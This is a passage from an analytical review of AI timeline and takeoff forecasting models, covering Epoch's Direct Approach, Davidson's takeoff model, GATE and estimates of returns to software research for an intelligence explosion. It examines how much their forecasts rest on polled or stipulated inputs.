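Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, since an AI could transform science without writing exactly as scientists do. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, published by Epoch AI, calls it a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The forecast holds if scaling laws continue and several simplifications about language and judges introduce little error. He asks for a clearer list of those assumptions, perhaps as a chart.

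### The number from the poll

Epoch AI chose scientific research as the task to imitate and estimated that a typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long. It had no reliable data for the slowdown factor, which it describes as "perhaps the most subjective of all the parameters". Barnett and Besiroglu polled Epoch's staff and averaged the replies, using whichever kind of average they thought more appropriate. The resulting distribution in the forecasting model has a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290.

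For a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1 after reading one paper, the formula gives a compute requirement for transformative AI of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP at the median slowdown of 53.1. The requirement is 2 × 10^35 FLOP at a slowdown of 9.84 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 290. Moving this one elicited judgement across the middle 70% of its range, from 9.84 to 290, therefore changes the requirement by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Liu assumes 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, so the requirement is little more than twice GPT-4's compute at the high slowdown and about 8 billion times at the low one. DeepMind's 400 training runs do not narrow this range, because they contain no human judges.

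The factor also depends on who the judge is. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a judge with special tools and unlimited time. A more skilled judge means a smaller *s*, which raises the requirement and therefore the upper bound. Sempere objects to the idea of a constant slowdown altogether. He argues that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and he suspects that people also misread evidence, counting it towards the wrong side.

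Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown using data from "Human or Not?", an online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after an estimated 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared that with a perfect judge of GPT-4's text and put the slowdown between 5 and 14, at the low end of the poll. The evidence is weak because the game used several different bots and its players were not trained judges of scientific papers, but it suggests a much larger requirement than the poll's median does.

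Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a better experiment for measuring the slowdown factor, and few other stipulated inputs in AI forecasting come with such a clear plan for replacing them. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word, stop when 90% confident of its source, and earn rewards for speed and good calibration. Comparing their speed with a perfect judge's would give the slowdown factor and test whether it is constant across different kinds of text.

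The required length of text also came from a poll. Epoch AI anchored it to the length of a paper, but gave it an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers. Using 21,000 instead of 5,600 in the example adds 3.7 orders of magnitude.

### Two corrections by hand

The poll's wide ranges put some probability on compute requirements that developers had already met. The largest training run at the time had used about 10^25 FLOP without producing transformative AI, so Epoch AI shifted probability away from requirements near or below that level.

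The observation behind this shift is as well established as any in the model, but it doesn't determine how large the shift should be. Deleting everything below 10^25 would leave an abrupt cutoff in the distribution, and failure at 10^25 is also some evidence against 2 × 10^25. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that they lacked "a principled method". They assumed that transformative AI might occur at random in any year, at a rate that rises with the size of training runs, and Epoch AI set the exponent of that relationship to 0.3.

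A second correction is not based on any observation. The method yields an upper bound, but a forecast needs a central estimate, so Epoch AI scaled the whole distribution towards 10^25 by a factor of 5/7. A requirement of 10^32, 7 orders of magnitude above that point, becomes 10^30, 5 orders above it. Epoch AI reasoned that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, which supports a reduction but not this particular fraction.

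### Errors in the fitted law

The scaling law seemed the more secure of the method's two parts. Hoffmann's team had estimated it in three ways, and the Direct Approach took its constants from the third, which fits the equation above to all the training runs at once. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

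| Constant | Original | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| *α* | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| *β* | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Two mistakes explain the difference. DeepMind's fitting software stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The paper also rounded its constants, printing *β* as 0.28. At 100 billion training tokens, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13%.

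The early stop also made the error range too narrow, because the software barely moved from its starting values each time it recalculated the fit. Hoffmann's team reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

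The larger *β* partly offsets the large increase in *B*. At 100 billion tokens, *E* and the data term add up to 2.00 with the original constants and 2.01 with the new ones, but the data term, which is the loss due to limited data, falls from 0.30 to 0.20. This barely affects predictions of a model's total loss, but it matters for the Direct Approach, which uses only the part of the loss that training can remove.

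With the refitted constants, *L* − *E* falls faster, at about 2,700 ÷ *C*^0.178, and the requirement in the example drops from 3 × 10^30 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP. The early stop accounts for a factor of about 50 in that drop and rounding for less than a factor of two, although rounding caused most of the poor fit to DeepMind's data.

The extrapolation remains doubtful even after the refit. The models in DeepMind's data had up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, so their training compute was at most roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The example extends the curve about six orders of magnitude beyond that, to a point where *L* − *E* is only 0.022, which is smaller than the standard error on *E* alone (0.03). The models were also trained on internet text, whereas the target is scientific papers.

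*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms DeepMind's guidance on how to divide compute between model size and data, which was the original purpose of the Chinchilla results. That guidance depends on the ratio of the two exponents, while the Direct Approach depends on how fast the loss falls, so confirming the guidance does not settle how fast the loss falls. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices about the equation and the fitting procedure can change a study's conclusions.

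*Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's equation with an alternative. Both explain more than 99% of the variation in one dataset, but the alternative's error is about a third as large when extrapolating to bigger models. On the farthest extrapolations in that dataset, the two equations do about equally badly.

### What the inputs do to the date

*Now THIS is forecasting*, by Convergence Analysis, a research group outside Epoch, tested how these inputs affect the forecast. It used a version with a median date of 2033 and an 80% interval of 6.6 to 433 for the slowdown factor.

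| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| Default inputs | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Required text ten times longer | 2057 |

Liu's estimate of 5 to 14 for the slowdown factor would put the median later than 2039. Raising the factor had little effect, and Convergence Analysis never got a median earlier than 2025, because the correction for 10^25 FLOP removes most of the probability that a high slowdown would otherwise give to very early dates.

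The website did not let users change the scaling law, so Convergence Analysis put the refitted constants into an older notebook version of the model, which had different settings. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The size of the shift applies roughly to Epoch AI's published forecast, but the medians and probabilities themselves do not.

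The growth inputs matter too. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute applied their earlier exercise to the Direct Approach, replacing Epoch AI's inputs for spending and algorithmic progress with superforecasters' answers. This moved the median from 2036 to 2065. Spending made the biggest difference, because the superforecasters expected it to grow by 6% to 11% a year rather than 34% to 91%, but their slower rate of algorithmic progress mattered almost as much. As with Cotra's model, they did not change the training requirement, so the exercise did not test the slowdown factor.

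Epoch AI's page now gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 91% by 2100. It describes the default values as "calibrated on historical estimates", which is much more accurate for the growth trends than for the training requirement. The page explains only further down that the slowdown factor, the length of text and the limit on algorithmic progress came from staff polls.

Epoch AI says the 2029 output illustrates what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and is not its authors' all-things-considered view. It also hasn't kept the model up to date. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch AI intended to add the corrected scaling law, but the page's list of changes ends in March 2024, a month before the replication appeared, and the text still gives the old exponents.

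Erdil, who co-wrote the replication, has since argued for a much later date without using the method. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, based on trends in AI revenue and the computing power needed to run AI systems. He noted that many of his colleagues at Epoch AI expected it sooner. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI set the training requirement in its larger economic model, GATE, by the same method as biological anchors.

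## Davidson's takeoff model and GATE: assumptions the reader can change

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach both extrapolate trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and assume that AI's capabilities do not affect those trends. Tom Davidson dropped that simplification in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, AI that can do part of the economy's work speeds up research on better AI and attracts more funding for that research.

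Davidson mainly wanted to know how long takeoff would last. He measured it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year. The model also produces a date for full automation, and readers can enter their own inputs on its website.

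### The gap and the speed of crossing it

In Davidson's main setting, training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Training one that can do 20% of these tasks takes 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP. Davidson calls this ratio the *effective FLOP gap*. For his simulations, he took Cotra's distribution for the training requirement of "transformative" AI and moved it up by one order of magnitude, since full automation is a higher bar.

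No dataset measures the gap, so Davidson estimated it from weak evidence. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 5 orders of magnitude. "Extrapolating heroically" from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggested 1 or 2. If the hardest tasks need training on month-long problems and the easier ones do not, the gap exceeds 5. He settled on 4 and considered anything from about 1 to 8 plausible.

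As in Cotra's model, better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher spending close the gap. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which includes only human effort, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts 8 years. Adding bottlenecks lengthens takeoff to about 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution shortens it to about 5.

If AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would raise the multiplier to 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 2 to 8. The power of 3 follows from Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit total research output, for which he had only "weakly-relevant" evidence.

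Davidson also chose the rule for spending. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up", and growth in the labour and capital devoted to hardware research jumps from about 4% to 17% a year. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run also begins to triple every year until it reaches a cap. He looked for precedents in wartime munitions production and in American defence and space research after the Second World War, but describes the investment rules as "hacky assumptions".

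### A law of diminishing returns to research

The model turns research into progress through a semi-endogenous growth law. Progress comes from research that happens inside the model, but research gets harder as progress accumulates, so steady progress requires ever more research. *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's economic model of automation, writes out a law of this kind:

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *I^λ* ÷ *S^φ*

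*S* is the efficiency of software, *I* is the research effort, and *θ* is a constant that makes the equation match current growth. Hardware has its own equation and constants. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace of improvement, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. If *φ* is above 0, each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

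When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows *λ* ÷ *φ* times as fast. Davidson fitted this ratio, called the returns to research, to historical data. He found that each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about 5 doublings of hardware efficiency and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

The hardware figure has better evidence than the software figure. *GATE* cites it as 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. The software figure combines a spending estimate that Davidson calls "shaky" with an assumption borrowed from Cotra, that software for advanced AI doubles in efficiency only every 2.5 years. Most measurements he had seen put the doubling time at one to two years. With the same spending, a doubling time of one year would have given returns of about 3 instead of 1.25. However, *GATE* also cites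 a study that supports the lower number, having found returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess.

The separate values of *λ* and *φ* are less certain than their ratio. A *λ* of 0.4 with a *φ* of 0.32 gives the same long-run returns as 0.8 with 0.64, but the second pair makes the model respond much more sharply to a sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers. *GATE* takes its *λ* of 0.4 from Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data.

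### Which inputs matter most

Davidson and Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples. For each input, half the draws fell between a "conservative" value and Davidson's best guess, and half between the best guess and an "aggressive" value. Davidson chose all three values and the correlations between inputs. The simulation redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Redrawing these combinations reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

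He then repeated the exercise with a lower training requirement.

| | Main simulation | Lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Median training requirement | about 10^36 FLOP | about 10^31 FLOP |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 10th to 90th percentile | 2029 to 2100 or later | 2027 to 2054 |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

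The takeoff figures count only the runs that reached full automation by 2100.

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement affected the length of takeoff most, followed by the effective FLOP gap, and these two inputs have the least data behind them. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, set by *λ*, ranked third, and the returns to software research ranked fourth.

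Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this ranking as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". It changes one input at a time, a common weakness that matters here because the inputs interact strongly. For example, the requirement limits how large the gap can be, because AI that can do 20% of tasks must need more compute than developers have already used.

Davidson adjusted the simulation's output by hand to reach his own view. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, in case progress comes in jumps, and otherwise made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for delays in gathering data and deploying AI. His median stayed at 3 years, while the 10th and 90th percentiles moved out to 0.3 and 20 years. He listed these numbers in a separate table headed "Beliefs of the author", so readers can see how much his adjustments changed the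 distribution.

### Why a smaller gap delays full automation

If full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP, a smaller gap between that requirement and the one for automating 20% of tasks shortens takeoff but delays full automation. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks once training runs reach 10^32 FLOP, and from then on it gives researchers substantial help. With a gap of 2, that help arrives only at 10^34 FLOP, so people have to do more of the work without it. In the model, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years.

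This follows from the equations, but critics doubt that people can learn much about the world from it, because it requires the size of the gap to vary while everything else stays the same. If companies have great difficulty fitting AI into their work, that is a reason to expect both a wide gap and AI that is a poor substitute for human researchers. If the user widens the gap to 7 orders of magnitude, makes human tasks harder to replace and stops AI from compensating for a smaller training run by thinking longer, takeoff becomes slower and full automation comes later.

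Critics also found an assumption in the code that the website does not show as an input. The code uses the size of the gap to place every other level of automation, including those below 20%. In the main setting, AI can do 5% of tasks at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. If a user assumes that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32, the gap grows to 7 orders of magnitude and the 5% threshold falls to about 3 × 10^29. Investors then wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though the user only made the hardest tasks harder to automate.

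Davidson replies that if tasks bunch together above the 20% mark, they probably bunch together below it too. That is plausible when the evidence concerns AI in general, but it doesn't apply to a user who has learned something only about the hardest tasks. The curve also conflicts with his own expectation that the step from about 1% to 20% would be at least roughly as large as the step from 20% to 100%. In the code, it is about half as large.

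### What moved the date from 2040

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the model gave a date of 2044, or about five years earlier when he assumed AI could make up for a smaller training run by using more compute at runtime. AI Futures Project gives the model's original date as 2040 and reports that newer data move it to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson expected.

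Faster growth explains only part of the move to the late 2020s. Using the observed growth in effective compute, about 12-fold a year, moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP would on its own move it to 2032, and the two changes together move it to late 2028. The lower requirement combines a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with Davidson's assumed gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation.

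A revised judgement therefore changed the forecast at least as much as the new measurements did. This also weakens Alexander's defence of biological anchors, which relied on the updated model's date of about 2030 as evidence that correcting the growth rates was enough.

### GATE's three modules and their inputs

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) extends the same approach to the whole economy. Its first module turns investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" to do them. The third calculates how much the economy produces and how much of that it reinvests in AI. GATE replaces Davidson's wake-up rule with an imaginary planner who divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over the long run.

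The second module starts with 10% of tasks automated. The share stays there until training compute reaches a threshold, then rises to 100% in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The training requirement sets where the line ends, and the effective FLOP gap sets where it starts.

An appendix explains where each input came from. The table gives a selection.

| Input | Default | Justification |
|---|---|---|
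| Yearly loss of computing hardware | 30% | Failure records of 18,688 chips in one supercomputer |
| Risk aversion | 1.45 | A review of 2,735 published estimates, then adjusted |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Davidson's fit to data on graphics chips |
| Effect of more researchers | 0.4 | "Weakly" anchored to Stockfish |
| Conversion of money into research labour | 0.35 | No source given |
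| Training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | Cotra's report |
| Effective FLOP gap | about 6 orders of magnitude | "Weak evidence" |
| Ceiling on software progress | 10,000-fold | "Highly speculative" |

The more important numbers in *GATE* tend to have weaker evidence. Thousands of failure records support the figure for wear on chips, but the evidence for the gap is weak, even though *GATE* calls the gap the main control on the speed of automation. The appendix gives three rough arguments for the software ceiling, which suggest possible gains of about 10, 12 and 4 orders of magnitude. It lists the default as 10^4 in a table but 10^5 in the text.

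*GATE* also uses an assumed number, 0.35, to scale down returns fitted to historical data. It measures research effort in money, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get a *λ* of 0.14, but it calculates *φ* from the original 0.4. The returns to an extra dollar of research are then about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software, roughly a third of the historical figures of 5.2 and 1.25. The adjustment makes sense if extra money mostly bids up salaries, but its size depends entirely on the 0.35.

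### Conditional forecasts and the date of 2034

In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI states that the outputs are conditional forecasts and do not represent its view of the future. It recommends using the model to study general patterns and calls the model's quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

The default output justifies that warning. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. *GATE*'s starting figures for spending on chips, hardware research and software research total about $300 billion, so the simulated economy starts by spending more than 60 times as much as the real one. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as further work needed to make the predictions realistic.

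With its median settings, GATE reaches full automation in 2034, according to AI Futures Project. That is six years earlier than Davidson's original date, even though GATE's training requirement is about three times higher. The date is earlier partly because GATE's planner invests enormous sums, at a level Epoch AI itself describes as unrealistic. Faster software progress also contributes, starting at 70% a year in GATE compared with about 28% a year in Davidson's model.

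People who cite such results tend to leave out the disclaimers. AI Futures Project writes that GATE "predicts AGI in 2034", although it does mention the median parameters. In his Astral Codex Ten review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that Davidson "predicts it will take about three years" to get from 20% to 100%. Three years was Davidson's median, but he also gave a one in five chance of more than 10 years and a one in ten chance of less than four months. Two examples cannot show how most readers understand these models, but both come from people who know the field well, and less expert readers are hardly more likely to supply the missing conditions.

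Part of the problem is that every slider needs a default setting. Epoch AI can decline to endorse 2034, but it chose the defaults that produce that date, and anyone comparing forecasts needs one number per model.

### What a slider cannot alter

Sliders let readers see directly how much a doubtful number changes the predicted date, which Cotra's written warnings did not. Someone who thinks 10^36 FLOP is far too high can enter another value and see the new date. Publishing the code helped even more, because critics could then find the curve that links the gap to early automation.

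The range of a slider is also an assumption. GATE accepts training requirements between 10^33 and 10^41 FLOP. Davidson's model gives 2028 with a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is below that range. The median requirement in his lower-requirement simulation is also below it. Readers cannot test either value within GATE's stated limits.

GATE's complexity also makes its results harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the model as having more than forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method, with optional features that can make it "especially unstable". The documentation advises users who get a surprising result to check whether it persists when they change the settings slightly, because the software may not have found the planner's best plan. If a date jumps when a user moves a slider, the cause could be the model's economics or a numerical error.

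Users cannot change most of the equations in either model. Both models reduce AI progress to effective compute and leave out the supply of training data. Davidson's model has no delay between developing an AI and deploying it. GATE's default settings allow software alone to replace human labour in every task, including tasks that would need robots. Users can change how much compute full automation takes in each model, but they cannot remove the assumption that some amount of compute is enough.

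Even GATE's optional uncertainty feature assumes that AI will eventually be able to do everything. The feature gives the planner several possible automation curves, some of which level off before full automation, and the planner invests more cautiously as a result. Users can set how strongly the planner doubts that full automation is possible, but the simulated world still follows the curve that ends at 100%, and the planner eventually learns this.

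## Estimating whether AI research would speed itself up

Davidson's model and GATE both include the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input counts all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do. How far AI could speed up its own improvement without new hardware depends heavily on *r*.

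Researchers estimate *r* to judge whether there could be a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two opposing forces. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more work because the easy ones run out. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below.

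Suppose AI already does all the research, and cumulative research input doubles in the first 12 months. Doubling it again takes twice as much work. If *r* is 1.4, software is now 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as efficient, which makes the AI workforce 2.6 times as large. The second doubling takes 12 × 2 ÷ 2.6, or about 9 months, and the third takes about 7. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce has grown only 1.6-fold, so the second doubling takes about 15 months and the third about 18. These figures assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the times change more gradually but in the same direction.

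### Measurements of *r*

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for five kinds of software. The chess range below is a 95% interval calculated from the paper's standard error, and the other ranges are the paper's 90% intervals.

| Field | Period | Measure of research input | *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | to 2023 | Tests of proposed changes to the Stockfish program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
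| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only chess has a detailed record, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of tests. For each of the other fields, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had a single average growth rate. They started from a wide range of possible values, about 0.03 to 37, and used that rate to narrow it. They caution that so little data cannot show whether the equation is right, and that the results depend on how they counted researchers.

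A cruder method is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. For chess this gives 55% ÷ 23%, or about 2.4, which is nearly three times the fitted value and, unlike the fitted value, above the threshold.

The estimate also depends on what is counted as output. The number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how much compute it takes to run a model, but the computer vision data measure how much it takes to train one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* mentions this mismatch, gives the most weight to chess because its data are best, and concludes that there is no strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

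Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for language models at 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, using the number of published papers as the input. They distrust this input measure because it leaves out ideas from other fields that language models also benefit from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including more of it could raise *r*.

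### From a measured 1.4 to an assumed 1.2

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after AI fully automates AI research. They started from the computer vision estimate, which they considered the best available, and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | *r* afterwards | Basis |
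|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 1.4 | Fitted to computer vision data |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, human productivity studies 2.5 |
| Developers also improve models after training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers would have no larger hardware to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
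| Returns will have worsened by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Past progress, with a stipulated limit on software |

The final value is close to the measured one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Dropping the second adjustment, for which Davidson and Houlden cite no measurement, would leave *r* at about 0.8, and research would slow down instead of speeding up. Starting from the chess estimate would give about 0.7, although some of the adjustments make little sense for a chess program.

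Even the adjustment with the clearest data is uncertain. It compares Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image classifiers with the later estimate of about 9 months, but the later estimate's wide interval easily includes 16 months, so the two may not differ.

Davidson and Houlden then set the range for *r* at 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three below and above 1.2, and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, a figure that follows entirely from the midpoint and width they chose.

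### The other inputs and the result

The simulation has three more uncertain inputs.

| Input | Median | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 8 times | 2 to 32 | Surveys and a simple economic model gave 10 to 28, lowered by judgement |
| Distance to the limits of software | 11 orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 | Comparison with the human brain, and guesses |
| Doublings in the pace of progress per doubling of parallel labour | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.6 | Stipulated |

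The initial speed-up is the effect of replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. One of the surveys used to estimate it had five respondents. The limits of software are even harder to estimate. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the paper, one of its authors explained that the method was largely to ask people for guesses and have others review the results. The author agreed that it was fair to call the true uncertainty much larger than the simulated range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

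In the Monte Carlo simulation, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years' worth did in 18%. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

To test sensitivity, they varied the initial speed-up, *r* and the distance to the limits one at a time and plotted the runs. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. The effect of *r* depends on *p*, the input for parallel labour, because each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Even if *r* never fell, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled. The assumed eightfold jump at the start therefore matters much more to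 the median case than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1. At the top of its range, *r* matters a great deal, because the pace doubles after fewer than five doublings of software.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually. Because this takeover begins earlier, they raised the median *r* to 1.7 and the distance to the limits to 14 orders of magnitude. The share of runs in which ten years of progress fitted into one rose from 17% to 32%.

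### Whether AI labour can make up for scarce compute

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a software intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers without adding compute. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, adding researchers speeds up research only up to a fixed maximum. Davidson and Houlden set it at exactly 1.

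Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that a shortage of compute could stop the acceleration early. They doubted the acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, but acknowledged that they knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter".

Even with a maximum, the speed-up could be large. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that, for an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times faster. That figure is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and compute have equal weight in the equation, the maximum falls to 4 times at an elasticity of 0.67 and to 2 times at 0.5.

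Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are good substitutes. On that basis, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

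They then considered that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, and that such experiments become more expensive as those models grow. Adding the compute used for training to the same regression changed the estimate to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The first estimate makes an explosion possible if *r* is high enough, while the second practically rules it out. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right.

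The data cannot easily settle the matter because a crucial part of them is assumed. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio determines how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is the key input to the second version. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

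Compute can prevent an explosion even at an elasticity of exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill explain that *r* should then be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Based on guesses about what companies spend, they put compute's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates also end up below 1.

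Davidson and Houlden reduced *r* much less for the same problem, from 4 to 3. Their equation gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as the workforce, labour would account for only half of past progress, and *r* would fall to 2 at this step and to about 0.8 by the end of their calculation. They chose a smaller reduction partly because companies' largest models have grown along with their compute, so the extra compute has not let them run more experiments at that scale. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns the same unmeasured quantity that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

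### Estimates from 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They discuss compute separately and call the evidence on it mixed. Readers who see only the range would not know that Ho and Whitfill's own correction for compute puts all of it below the threshold.

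*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that a single *r* combines. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both, because efficiency gains alone leave research held back by the tasks that still need people, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

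The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability, which Tadepalli derives partly from METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In 49% of 200,000 Monte Carlo runs, both exceeded 1. Tadepalli stresses that this is the share of runs that produced an explosion given the chosen ranges, not the probability of one.

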